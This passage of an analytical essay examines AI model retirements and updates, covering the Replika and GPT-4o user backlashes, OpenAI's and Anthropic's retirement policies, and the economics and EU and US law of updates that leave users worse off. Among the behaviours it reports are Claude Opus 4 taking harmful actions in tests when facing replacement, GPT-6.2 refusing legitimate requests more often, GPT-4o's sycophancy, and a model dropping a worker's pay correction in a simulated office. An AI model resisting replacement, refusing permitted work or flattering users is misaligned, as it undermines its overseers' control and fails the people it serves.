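OpenAI could have learned from an earlier case. Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner, removed erotic role-play in February 2023. Italy's data protection authority had ordered it to stop processing Italians' data because of reports that minors could see sexual content. (*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) instead attributes the removal to users' outrage at unwanted sexual remarks from the chatbot, which would mean the feature had also been hurting some of them.) In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) compared 12,793 posts in Reddit's Replika forums from before and after 3 February. They used software to classify the mood of each post and a list of phrases to find mentions of mental health problems. Negative posts rose from an average of 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Mentions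 of mental health problems rose from 4 posts (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). The share of negative posts did not rise in the same way in early 2022 or after another Replika update, so the removal probably caused the change in mood. The study can't show how many users became ill, because distressed people may have posted more, and the researchers acknowledge that this part of their work doesn't establish causation. On 24 March, Replika's owner let people who had joined before February return to the old version.

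### A loss that benchmarks miss

On a sympathetic reading of the GPT-4o protest, users lost something valuable that OpenAI's tests did not measure. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's answers, with web search on, were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. That matters much more to someone who asks about medicines than to someone who talks to the model for company. OpenAI acknowledged that reducing flattery can make users less satisfied. Altman also called the sudden removal of models that people used in their work "a mistake".

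De Freitas and colleagues found experimental evidence that an update can feel like a loss even when it improves the software. They asked 302 users of companion apps to imagine one of three updates. In one, the companion became able to talk to thousands more people at once and to love hundreds of them. Participants rated this version as more capable than the original, but their average mourning score was 40 out of 100, compared with 14 when nothing changed. Better language skills alone raised the score only to 21. The experiment suggests that people judge a companion partly by how an update affects their relationship with it.

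Another experiment asked 320 users to imagine that their companion had become cold and rejected attempts to spend time together. Mourning averaged 51, or 39 when the company let users return to the old version. This supports the decision to restore GPT-4o, although 39 was still well above the average of 8 among users whose companion had not changed and who had no such option. Both experiments used imagined updates to a companion app, so they don't measure how strongly ChatGPT users reacted to a real one.

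Some people also report lasting benefits from such relationships. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, classified about 23% of discussions as being about healing or personal change. These are people's own accounts, with no comparison group, so some might have recovered without the chatbot, though they are the best judges of whether they valued it.

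### A small protest and a harmful attachment

On a more critical reading, a few very active people made the protest look larger than it was. Lai's figures fit this, since ten accounts produced more than a quarter of the posts. Nick Turley of OpenAI said that ChatGPT use had risen since GPT-5's launch, according to The Verge's *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* (2025). When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

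The rise in use is weak evidence that people were content. A major launch attracts curious visitors, and someone who dislikes the new model may keep using ChatGPT because their conversations are there. Even if only one in 10,000 weekly users had lost something important, that would have been 70,000 people.

Critics can also argue that some users were better off without GPT-4o. Just before GPT-5 launched, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. In tests designed to provoke flattery, GPT-5 reduced the share of flattering replies from 14.5% to less than 6%. A Wall Street Journal analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations posted online, cited by Platformer, found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them. The conversations went back to May 2023, before GPT-4o existed, and people had chosen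 to publish them, so they can't be used to estimate how often GPT-4o did this.

Research on the chatbot Replika gives a clearer idea of how attachment can become harmful. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a study by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021. They found dependence similar to that in dysfunctional human relationships. Some users felt that Replika had needs and that they had to look after it. The same users could also find it comforting, which makes self-reported benefit hard to interpret. A person may value a chatbot because it helps them, because they have become dependent on it, or both.

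The two readings are compatible, because a small protest can include serious losses, and a tone that comforts one lonely person can encourage another's delusion. If the attachment to GPT-4o was mostly valuable, OpenAI was right to restore the model but unfair to leave out free users. If it was mostly harmful, OpenAI resumed selling access to some of the people at risk. Lai's and Naito's posts are not enough to determine which is true, because they record what people felt about the model, not how their lives went with or without it.

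Commentators agree more about the lack of warning. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison summarizes, thought ChatGPT should be more careful when people ask for advice about their lives. But she also said that people who already rely on it for such advice could suffer if they lost it suddenly. Platformer argues for at least several months' notice unless a model threatens catastrophic harm. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was making ChatGPT simpler to use. It did not claim that GPT-4o posed such a threat, and it offered the model to paying customers again within days.

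## Model retirements in 2026: GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 3

After the protest of August 2025, paying ChatGPT users kept GPT-4o for another six months. OpenAI removed it for good on 13 February 2026 and has since removed newer models much sooner after their release. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, which also had devoted users, on 5 January 2026, but let paying subscribers keep using it.

### Fifteen days' notice for GPT-4o

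OpenAI announced GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT on 29 January, 15 days in advance. It removed GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and GPT-5 on the same day as GPT-4o. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" in August. Fifteen days was better than no warning, which is what users got the first time, but it was short for anyone in the middle of a long project.

OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o because some Plus and Pro subscribers needed more time to move work such as brainstorming creative ideas to other models, and because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said it had since addressed both concerns by giving GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 better personalities and making them more helpful with creative work, and by letting users adjust ChatGPT's tone, warmth and enthusiasm.

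ABP Live's *OpenAI May Kill ChatGPT-4o For Good, & Users Are Furious About It* reported that Altman had recently admitted that GPT-5.2 wrote less well because OpenAI had concentrated on coding, reasoning and mathematics. A warmth setting wouldn't fix that, so people who used GPT-4o for its writing had reason to doubt that the replacement was ready.

### What the 0.1% counts

OpenAI's other argument was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but it didn't say how many people that was. Storyboard18's *'We hear you'* (2025) reported that ChatGPT had more than 700 million users in August 2025. A year later, OpenAI's Japanese-language announcement *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026) put the number at 1 billion a week. If the 0.1% is a share of weekly users, about 700,000 to 1 million people chose GPT-4o on an average day. If it is a share of daily users, the number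 is lower, because many weekly users don't use ChatGPT every day.

A daily count also misses occasional users. Suppose 500,000 people chose GPT-4o on a typical day, and each user did so only two days a week. Then 1.75 million people (500,000 × 7 ÷ 2) would use it over a week.

Some users objected that OpenAI's own decisions had lowered the figure. ABP Live quotes one person on X who argued that use of GPT-4o fell only because OpenAI had made GPT-5.2 the default and put GPT-4o behind a paywall. Some people surely also switched because they preferred the newer model. But free users had been unable to choose GPT-4o since August, and OpenAI presumably included them in the total. If 5% of ChatGPT users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. Paying users still had to select it from a menu, because GPT-5.2 was the default.

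OpenAI had said in August that usage would decide how long GPT-4o stayed available. Altman similarly said GPT-4.1 would return only if there was "enough demand" from Plus subscribers, according to Storyboard18. OpenAI controlled the price and the default model while it was measuring demand.

The figure probably includes many of the people who lost most from the removal, since those who pay for an old model and select it every day are likely to care about it. But it leaves out free users, who had already lost the model, and it is a poor guide to how many people would have chosen GPT-4o if both models had been equally easy to use. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the removal, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. That is far below any of the estimates above, but most people who dislike a change never sign a petition about it.

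### The safety case for removing GPT-4o

OpenAI's notice gave no safety reason for removing GPT-4o, although there was a serious one. OpenAI had already acknowledged that the model flattered users (sycophancy) and missed signs of delusion, and The Decoder reported that doctors had linked it to psychotic episodes. The link doesn't prove that the model caused the episodes, because people who are becoming ill may also talk to a chatbot more. But a chatbot that agrees with a delusion could plausibly make it worse, and the people affected may be among those who most want to keep it. User demand alone therefore can't settle whether the model should stay.

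Several families have sued OpenAI. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, claimed that his conversations with ChatGPT, which then used GPT-4o, had contributed to his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. The plaintiffs in seven more lawsuits, filed that November, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. These allegations don't show how often the model harmed people.

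OpenAI's decisions fit poorly with the view that GPT-4o was too dangerous to offer. The company sold access to the model for six months after the protest, and it kept the model in the API for another 11 months after removing it from ChatGPT. During those 11 months, any developer could build a companion app on it. Developers can add their own safeguards, but some won't.

OpenAI also had a way to reduce the danger without removing the model. By October 2025, ChatGPT was automatically sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to models better able to handle them. That month, OpenAI began sending them to an improved GPT-5 Instant when the user had chosen a non-reasoning model such as GPT-4o. Someone could therefore write fiction with GPT-4o and still get a newer model's reply in a crisis. The method is less suited to dependence that builds over months,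 because no single message has to show distress.

The evidence supports limiting GPT-4o, and perhaps removing it, but not removing it with 15 days' notice. If OpenAI was worried about users becoming dependent on the model, it had more reason to prepare them for the change.

### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol

The removals that followed gave ChatGPT users between 30 and 90 days.

| Model | Announced | Leaves ChatGPT | Days' notice |
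|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-5.1 | 11 December 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 90 |
| GPT-5 Thinking mini | 18 March 2026 | 17 April 2026 | 30 |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 |
| o3 | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23 November 2026 | 23 December 2026 | 30 |

The December date for GPT-5.1 comes from BGR's *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Week* (2025), which reported that paying users would keep both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 for three months after the launch of GPT-5.2. OpenAI kept GPT-5.1 available that long but removed GPT-5 about a month earlier.

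On the same day, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 and o3, citing "limited usage" for both, but it gave o3 users three times as much notice. Only paying users could reach either model, and they had to find it through the settings, so low use is again weak evidence of low demand. Paying users could also keep using the canvas workspace with the older models for a while after OpenAI removed it from GPT-5.5.

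Developers kept access to o3 until December. GPT-5.5 has no API shutdown date yet, according to TecAdmin, but it seems to have been removed from the ChatGPT menu by 23 November. Clubic's *ChatGPT passe à GPT-6.2* names only GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 as earlier generations users could still select.

GPT-5.6 Sol reached paying ChatGPT users on 9 July 2026. When GPT-6 arrived in the Chat tab on 7 October, users who had selected "Latest" moved to it, while those who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on Sol. This choice was much like the one between an alias and a snapshot in the API. Users will have 77 days to compare the two models before Sol is removed, whereas in August 2025 most users had no overlap between the old and new models.

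On 21 November, OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still stated that the arrival of GPT-6 did not retire older models. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6.2 in Chat and announced that it would retire GPT-5.6 Sol on 23 December. This didn't contradict the help page, which referred only to GPT-6's arrival, but a user who had read the page as a promise about the coming months would have been mistaken.

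### Two generations back

OpenAI described the retirement as part of a general practice. In a follow-up to the announcement, it said that it would normally retire models two generations back as new ones arrived, to free computing capacity and give more people access to more capable models, according to ASCII.jp. Under this practice, a model's time in ChatGPT depends on how fast OpenAI releases new ones:

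time in ChatGPT = time until the second successor arrives + notice period

GPT-5.6 Sol was available for 137 days plus a 30-day notice period, or about five and a half months. GPT-6 could have less time, since its first successor in Chat came after 47 days. If the next took another 47 days and OpenAI again gave 30 days' notice, GPT-6 would leave on 8 February 2027, four months after it arrived. Someone who needed a month to learn what to trust it with would have three months to use that knowledge.

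The practice makes retirements less surprising, but users can't predict their dates without knowing what OpenAI counts as a generation. GPT-5.6 Sol is three releases behind in Work and Codex, the parts of ChatGPT for longer tasks and for programming, but two behind in Chat, because GPT-6.1 never appeared there. OpenAI is also removing GPT-5.6 Terra from Work and Codex on 23 December, although it seems to have had only one successor in the Terra line, GPT-6.1 Terra.

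The API can't fully make up for the loss either. On 6 August, OpenAI gave Chat its own version of GPT-5.6 Sol, tuned for everyday conversation. It gave more focused answers, used less unnecessary formatting and corrected users when agreeing would not help them. OpenAI said this version would be available only in Chat, and Work and Codex would keep theirs. A Chat user who signs up for the API after 23 December may find a model with the same name, but not the version they were used to. The alias chat-latest won't help, because it switches to newer models when ChatGPT does.

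### OpenAI's tests and users' complaints

OpenAI published test results for GPT-6.2, which Clubic reports. They compare it with GPT-6.

| What OpenAI tested | GPT-6 | GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding images | 47.4% | 71.7% |
| Following instructions in very difficult prompts | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Finding hard-to-find information online, at the highest reasoning level tested | 54.4% | 64.5% |
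| Following rules for under-18s in difficult conversations about emotional dependence on AI | 77.1% | 94.3% |
| Following rules for under-18s in difficult conversations about eating disorders | 77.2% | 92.9% |
| Departing from its default behaviour when a user legitimately asks | 60.6% | 48.6% |

Most of the scores improved, some by a lot. GPT-6.2 also made far fewer factual errors on requests where users had previously reported errors. The results on other factual questions were less clear, and in medicine, law and finance its error rates were similar to GPT-6's.

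The last row of the table shows a loss. GPT-6.2 is better at following instructions for rewriting text or changing code, but it sticks more closely to OpenAI's default rules of behaviour, even when a user has a good reason to ask for something else. For example, when a user asks for a case for one side of a controversial question, it is more likely to add the other side's arguments. A debating coach who needs a one-sided speech might reasonably prefer the old behaviour. GPT-6.2 also refuses legitimate requests slightly more often.

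These tests don't show whether users of GPT-5.6 Sol will be better off, because none of the published comparisons includes it. If GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 80% on the difficult prompts, GPT-6.2 would be slightly worse on them, despite its large gain over GPT-6. Xu and Wu found that one upgrade can undo changes made by the previous one, so the effect of skipping a version has to be measured directly. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave the API version of GPT-6.2 Sol 57 points on its index, against a median of 44 for similar models, but that score doesn't settle the question because Chat uses a different version, according to unwire.hk's *ChatGPT 對話分頁換上 GPT-6.2 Sol 付費先用 舊模型 12 月 23 日退役* (2026).

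Users, by contrast, compared the new models with GPT-5.6. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that fans of the old model consider GPT-6.2 inferior. Infobae found hundreds of posts on X and Reddit asking OpenAI to keep GPT-5.6 Sol. Some complained that GPT-6 summarized too heavily and lost nuance in its writing, while others found GPT-5.6 Sol more reliable for cybersecurity work. ASCII.jp describes users who valued it as a creative partner in Codex, compared its removal to losing a friend or were thinking of cancelling their subscriptions.

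As with the #keep4o posts, we can't tell from these complaints how many people are worse off, but some are specific enough to test. For the complaint about summarizing, a user could give both models the same long document and check which details each one keeps. That complaint concerns GPT-6, and GPT-6.2 may have fixed the problem, since it follows rewriting instructions better. The rise in refusals might affect people who work in cybersecurity, though Clubic doesn't say which kinds of requests the model refused. The complaint about creative work is harder to test. One Reddit user argued that moving documents and settings to a new model doesn't reproduce the rhythm of conversation with the old one.

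A search for news from 25 November onwards found no sign that OpenAI had changed its mind about GPT-5.6. The same users may soon face a second change. TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’* reports that OpenAI plans to merge Chat and Work in December and is testing the merged version with a small group of Pro subscribers. The title quotes one of these testers, who said that chat now behaved like a standard assistant and kept offering options. TechRadar's writer asked "How are you?" in the two existing modes and got a joke and an emoji in Chat, but only a polite reply in Work. Testers could get back something like the old Chat by choosing "Latest", though it wasn't clear whether that option would last.

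If both changes arrive in the same month, people who dislike the result will find it hard to tell whether the model or the product around it caused the problem. They may also lose custom GPTs as a way of adapting. These are versions of ChatGPT that users have set up with their own instructions, and OpenAI plans to retire them and offer a way to move them to plugins, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Someone who had used a custom GPT to recreate an older model's style would have to test it again after the move.

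### What Anthropic promised

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any model it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists.

Anthropic was concerned about more than the loss to users. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 took harmful actions when it faced replacement and had no other way to prevent it. Anthropic hopes that making retirement less final will make such behaviour less likely. It also interviews models before retiring them, partly because it is unsure whether they have interests. The Decoder argues that such gestures encourage vulnerable people to see chatbots as conscious.

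Keeping the weights doesn't give anyone access to the model. It means storing a set of files, and Anthropic calls it a small, low-cost step. To answer requests, a model also has to be loaded onto expensive processors, which must be ready even when few people are using it. A simple way to write the cost is:

total cost = number of models × fixed cost of each + number of requests × cost of each

When users move from an old model to a new one, the number of requests stays about the same, but once everyone has moved, the provider can stop paying the old model's fixed costs. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that costs grow roughly in line with the number of models, but the company has given no figures, so outsiders can't check how large those costs are.

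The fixed cost also explains why the number of users matters more than their share. If keeping an old model ready costs $6 million a year, 500,000 users could cover it for $12 each, which many would pay, but 5,000 users would have to pay $1,200 each, five times the price of a year's ChatGPT Plus subscription. According to ASCII.jp, a Reddit user suggested that OpenAI keep older models available with usage limits or an extra charge. That charge could be quite small for a model with several hundred thousand users, as GPT-4o may have had. It wouldn't help if the provider couldn't get enough processors at any price, and OpenAI said it retired GPT-5.6 to free computing capacity.

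### The exception for Claude Opus 3

Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it on 5 January 2026. All paying subscribers to claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, could still use the model, but free users could not. Developers could apply for API access, and Anthropic said it intended to approve requests liberally.

Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many people liked its character. The company described the model as playful, sensitive and prone to philosophical monologues. It also said Opus 3 was its most aligned model at release, meaning the one that best matched the behaviour and values its developers intended. OpenAI's situation was different, because keeping GPT-4o would have meant keeping a model known to flatter users. But people can become dependent on a well-behaved model too, and Anthropic's announcement didn't discuss whether continued access might encourage that.

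Anthropic has made this exception for one model and has not promised it for others. It said it was still working out when it could offer continued access, and it hopes eventually to find a way of preserving models that is fair and affordable at scale. It made six retirement announcements between December 2025 and November 2026, so keeping even one model from each would have meant serving six more models. Claude Opus 4.5 is due to retire on 22 January 2027. Anthropic will keep its weights, but users who have grown attached to it don't know whether anyone outside the company will be able to use the model after that.

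Anthropic hasn't published criteria for choosing which models to keep. "Many users find this model compelling" could also describe GPT-4o or GPT-5.6 Sol. Without a minimum number of users or some other test, people can't tell what it would take for their own model to be kept, and those who complain the most may have the best chance.

### What each side gets

Anthropic clearly treated paying chat users better when it retired Opus 3 than OpenAI did when it retired GPT-4o. Paying Opus 3 users could finish projects, compare the old model with new ones and switch when they were ready. OpenAI gave its users a fixed retirement date and a set of style controls. Those controls may be enough for someone who wanted warmer replies, but not for someone whose work depended on how GPT-4o wrote. Neither company gave free users a way to keep the old model.

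Developers are in almost the opposite position. Those who had built on GPT-4o could keep using it for 11 months after it left ChatGPT, without needing approval. Those who had built on Opus 3 had more than six months' notice, but needed Anthropic's approval to continue after the shutdown. That may suit a researcher or hobbyist, but a business would take a risk by relying on access that Anthropic grants case by case and hasn't promised for any fixed period.

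OpenAI's practice gives the company the most control over its costs. It has fewer models to run, maintain and check for safety problems, and it can move capacity to models that more people use. But it risks losing subscribers each time it retires a model, and with a new generation every few months, complaints may be as frequent. Anthropic pays to run one extra model and earns goodwill from the people who love it, while staying free to retire all the others. Because it keeps the weights, it can also reverse a retirement that proves to be a mistake. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back once, in August 2025, but did not promise to keep the model's weights when it announced the final removal.

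## Rules for updates that leave some users worse off

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves how long people could keep using GPT-4o and Claude Opus 3. Both companies want to retain their customers, but a company can still profit from an update when its users lose more than it gains.

### The customer who is about to leave

Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, examined a monopolist that chooses both the price and the quality of its product. All customers pay the same price, although some would pay much more. When the seller improves the product, it can raise the price only by what the improvement is worth to the customer closest to leaving, because a larger rise would drive that customer away. With the number of customers held constant:

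seller's extra revenue = number of customers × value of the change to the customer about to leave

benefit to customers before any price rise = number of customers × value of the change to the average customer

If these two values differ, the seller's interests diverge from its customers'. The seller is too ready to make a change that wavering customers want and loyal ones dislike, and has too little reason to make an improvement that only loyal customers would notice. Prices don't reveal the problem, because a loyal customer pays the same whether the product is worth slightly more to them than its price or three times its price.

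Chat subscription prices rarely change with each update, so the effect appears mainly in the number of subscribers. Suppose 1,000 loyal users pay $20 a month for a subscription, and each would pay up to $50. Another 500 people value it at $18 and don't subscribe. An update raises its value to them to $24, so they join, but lowers its value to each loyal user by $12, to $38. The loyal users stay because that is still more than the price.

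The newcomers gain $4 each, or $2,000 a month in total, while the loyal users lose $12,000. If each newcomer costs $5 a month to serve, the provider makes an extra $7,500. It sees 500 new subscriptions and no cancellations, so it has good commercial reason to consider the update a success. OpenAI observed that ChatGPT use rose after the launch of GPT-5, which could happen with an update like this one or with one that nearly everyone liked.

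OpenAI and Anthropic have competitors, so unhappy users can switch. But switching takes work, and no competitor could offer GPT-4o. In the study of open-source projects, only 8% of migrations were to another provider. When users are less likely to leave, their losses have less effect on the provider's income.

### Losses that the winners could repay

The next table compares this update with two alternatives. In one, loyal users lose only $6 each. In the other, the provider spends $4,000 a month to keep the old version running for them at no extra charge.

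| Monthly effect | Loyal users lose $12 each | Loyal users lose $6 each | Loyal users keep the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 loyal users | −$12,000 | −$6,000 | $0 |
| 500 newcomers | +$2,000 | +$2,000 | +$2,000 |
| Provider | +$7,500 | +$7,500 | +$3,500 |
| Total | −$2,500 | +$3,500 | +$5,500 |

Only the last option harms nobody, so economists would call it a Pareto improvement. When loyal users lose $6 each, the winners gain enough to compensate them. The provider could give each loyal user a $6 credit and still be $1,500 better off. Economists call this a potential Pareto improvement, or Kaldor–Hicks improvement, but loyal users remain worse off unless someone pays the credit. When loyal users lose $12 each, the winners' combined gains are too small to cover the losses.

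Keeping the old version produces the largest total, but the provider earns $4,000 less from it than from a forced update, so it might not choose this option without a rule or a contract. But if running the old version cost $7,000 a month and loyal users lost only $6 each, a credit would be a cheaper way to protect them.

In practice, the provider doesn't know what each person lost, and offering credits for losses would give people a reason to claim them. Measuring losses in dollars also gives more weight to wealthier people. A student who depends on an old model may be willing to pay less to keep it than a wealthy person who slightly prefers its jokes.

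### Losses outside the contract

Economists normally use "externality" for a cost that falls on someone who has no part in a transaction. By that definition, a subscriber's loss from an update is mostly not an externality, because the subscriber deals directly with the provider and could, in principle, pay for a promise that the model won't change. The market may handle such losses badly, for the reason Spence gives, but the two sides can agree on better terms.

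The loss is a true externality when it reaches someone outside that relationship. In Toloka's simulated office, GPT-5.6 closed a worker's pay correction without submitting it. The worker had no contract with OpenAI and no say in the employer's choice of model. The same would be true of a patient whose doctor trusted an updated model in the wrong cases. People who use an application built on a shared model are in between, because they have a contract with the application's developer but not with the company that changed the model.

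Notice and a right to cancel help subscribers, but not outsiders such as patients, who can't cancel their doctor's software. Protecting outsiders means placing duties on the business that uses the model, such as testing a new version before relying on it.

Old models can also harm people who don't use them. If a model writes insecure code, the developer may be happy with it while the application's users bear the risk. If a chatbot encourages a user's delusion, the user may want to keep the chatbot while their family suffers. A user's willingness to pay for an old version therefore doesn't settle whether the provider should offer it.

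### When EU law lets a consumer leave

European consumer law already contains a rule for updates that make a digital service worse. It is Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which each member state has to put into its own law. It covers services supplied over a period of time. A trader may change such a service beyond what is needed to keep it in line with the contract only if:

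- the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it
- the change costs the consumer nothing extra
- the trader informs the consumer clearly.

If the change harms the consumer's access or use in more than a minor way, the consumer may end the contract free of charge. The trader must explain this right, what will change, and when, reasonably far in advance and on a "durable medium", such as an email the consumer can keep. The consumer then has 30 days to end the contract, counted from the notice or the change, whichever comes later.

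Under Article 19, consumers lose this right to leave if the trader lets them keep the unmodified service at no additional cost and the old version still meets the contract. A contract can't take these protections away in advance.

Article 19 mostly doesn't cover businesses. It protects consumers, whom the European Union's explanatory recitals describe as people acting outside their trade, business, craft or profession. Article 19 itself therefore protects someone who uses a model to write birthday poems, but not the bookkeeper who sends invoices to the same model for work. Member states may extend the protection to start-ups and other small firms, and decide how to treat a contract that is partly for work.

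Free users can qualify for this right if they provide personal data that the company uses for more than supplying the service or meeting legal requirements. But the right helps them little, because they have no fee to recover and can already leave.

Member states can't add requirements on matters that the directive covers. The directive might therefore prevent a country from guaranteeing chat subscribers six months' notice of a model's removal.

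### Applying Article 19 to a forced change of model

The steps below apply the text of Article 19 to the example of a ChatGPT Plus subscriber in Germany who used GPT-4o to write stories for pleasure and lost access to it on 13 February 2026. Searches found no court ruling on such a case.

1. **Is the subscriber a consumer with a continuing service?** Probably yes, since the writing is a hobby and the subscription renews each month. The recitals expressly include software that people use over the internet.
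2. **Did OpenAI modify the service?** The subscriber could argue that the choice of models was part of what they had bought. OpenAI could answer that it sold access to ChatGPT, not to any particular model. Much depends on the wording of the contract and on what OpenAI said when selling it.
3. **Did the contract allow the change for a valid reason, at no extra cost?** Freeing capacity might count as a valid reason, but the contract has to provide for it.
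4. **Was the harm more than minor?** The directive calls for an objective assessment that takes account of the service's nature and purpose. A successor that constantly refused ordinary requests would be strong evidence. A preference for GPT-4o's humour would be harder to prove.
5. **Was the notice good enough?** OpenAI gave 15 days. Article 19 sets no number, so a court would have to decide whether that was "reasonably in advance". A notice that appeared only on a website might also fail the requirement for a durable medium.
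6. **How long did the subscriber have to leave?** If OpenAI gave proper notice on 29 January, the 30 days ran from the removal, which was later, until 15 March.

A successful claim under Article 19 would end the contract but would not bring GPT-4o back. A subscriber who cancelled halfway through a $20 month might recover about $10, which is poor compensation for someone who was partway through writing a novel with the model. The right is worth more to someone who has paid for a year.

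Campaigners have tried to use the rule. #keep4o's *EU / EEA Consumer Complaint Guide* (2026) provides a template for asking OpenAI to restore GPT-4o or refund part of the subscription. It advises people dissatisfied with the reply to contact their national European Consumer Centre, a free service for cross-border disputes. OpenAI can decline the centre's mediation. Searches found no published decision on such a complaint, though people may have sent some.

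The guide leaves out the exception for a trader that keeps the old version available, but that exception wouldn't have helped OpenAI in this case. It also cites tests in which GPT-5.2 refused 17.7% of harmless requests, compared with 4.0% for GPT-4o. A program scored the replies, and the campaign chose the evidence, so a court would need to know what kinds of requests the test included. If the figures held for ordinary use, they would support the claim that the harm was more than minor.

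The campaign also notes that Sam Altman said in a livestream on 28 October 2025 that OpenAI had no plan to retire GPT-4o. A statement about current plans is weaker than a promise to keep the model, but it could have influenced someone deciding whether to renew.

### Two German rulings on a streaming service

The closest court decisions are about television, not AI. In February 2024, Amazon began showing advertisements during films and series on Prime Video in Germany. Customers could avoid them by paying €2.99 a month on top of the usual €8.99. Those who didn't pay also lost the best picture and sound quality and Watch Party, a feature for watching together from different places.

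In December 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled against Amazon in LG München I's *Irreführung durch unwahre Angaben bei Änderung des Angebots beim Umfang der Werbeausstrahlung* (2025). The court found that customers had bought films without interruptions, relying partly on Amazon's own email, which repeatedly called the advertisements a "change". Amazon therefore needed customers' consent to add advertisements, and its email had misled them about that. The court ordered Amazon to send a correction once the judgment became final, which had not happened by July 2026.

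A higher court, the BayObLG, reached the opposite view that month in a separate claim for damages (*Erfolglose Klage einer Verbraucherzentrale gegen Streaming-Inhalte mit neuen Werbeformaten und Qualitätseinbußen*, 2026). More than 180,000 consumers had registered for the case. The judges found that the terms had promised neither ad-free films nor Watch Party, and that providing something for years didn't create a duty to continue. They gave little weight to old advertising that described the service as ad-free.

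On that reasoning, a user who had relied on GPT-4o for a year would have no claim to it unless the contract or a clear agreement included it. The Munich court's approach is more favourable to users, because it considered what paying customers could reasonably expect. But the court also held that Germany's version of Article 19 didn't apply to Prime Video, because the service wasn't a continuous supply in the legal sense. A chat account that someone uses every day might be different, but providers can now argue that it isn't a continuous supply either.

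In the damages case, the claims of customers who had paid the extra €2.99 couldn't proceed together, because each customer would have had to prove that Amazon's email caused the purchase. This problem is likely to be worse for AI, because an update helps some subscribers and harms others, depending on their work. A court might have to examine thousands of different uses, which collective actions are meant to avoid.

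Developers who build on a shared model have a separate route to complain under the EU's AI Act. They can report the model's provider for breaking certain rules, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Those rules cover areas such as documentation, copyright and serious risks. A developer could complain about missing documentation for a new version, but the rules don't entitle anyone to keep the old one.

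### Agreeing on changes in advance

Article 19 lets users leave after the provider has decided on a change, while US regulation of medical software can impose conditions on the change itself. Since December 2022, US law has expressly allowed medical device makers to submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

In its 2024 guidance on devices that use AI, the FDA recommends that a maker's plan for future changes describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The plan should include the standards that a new version has to meet in testing. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can release those changes without new applications, provided it follows the plan. A significant change outside the plan may need a new authorization.

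For the model that predicts which patients will return to hospital, a plan could allow retraining on new data but forbid any fall in accuracy for elderly patients. The doctor who relies on the model for those patients would then have some protection before the update arrived. A plan that set only an overall accuracy target would still allow accuracy to fall for elderly patients, so the choice of test groups matters as much as having a plan.

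General chatbots are harder to regulate this way than medical devices, which have a stated purpose, because a provider can't list everything people do with a chatbot. A provider could still make commitments in advance about a limited set of uses, such as extracting amounts from invoices or returning data in a fixed format, and tell users that everything else may change.

### A ceiling on negative flips

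Such a commitment could include a maximum negative flip rate, for example that an update may newly fail no more than 2% of the test cases. The provider would also need a ceiling for each type of use. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, an overall ceiling of 3% would permit an update that failed all 30 of the bookkeeper's invoices.

If there are many types of use, some would exceed their ceilings by chance. Repeated runs and a correction for multiple tests, like those Xu and Wu used, would reduce this problem but make testing more expensive.

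A strict ceiling could also block good models. A 4% ceiling on each test would have stopped every upgrade that Xu and Wu studied, including the move to GPT-5.5, despite its gains in mathematics. They deliberately used difficult tests, so the right ceiling for everyday work could be lower. Major new generations would still be delayed longest.

The provider would pay for the testing and for any training that reduces flips, and users would wait longer for the better model. A ceiling on flips therefore suits narrow services where a new mistake does much more harm than an old one. For a general chatbot, a better rule would let an update exceed the ceiling but require the provider to keep the old version for the affected uses until it had fixed the problem.

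Safety fixes need an exemption that applies to individual answers rather than the whole update. If the old model gave working instructions for an attack and the new one refuses, that shouldn't count as a negative flip. The provider should still have to report any invoices that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

### Publishing what got worse

A less restrictive rule would let the provider release any update but require it to publish the losses. For each type of use, the provider would report the share of cases that reliably improved and the share that reliably got worse. OpenAI already does part of this, since its published results for GPT-6.2 included a loss as well as gains.

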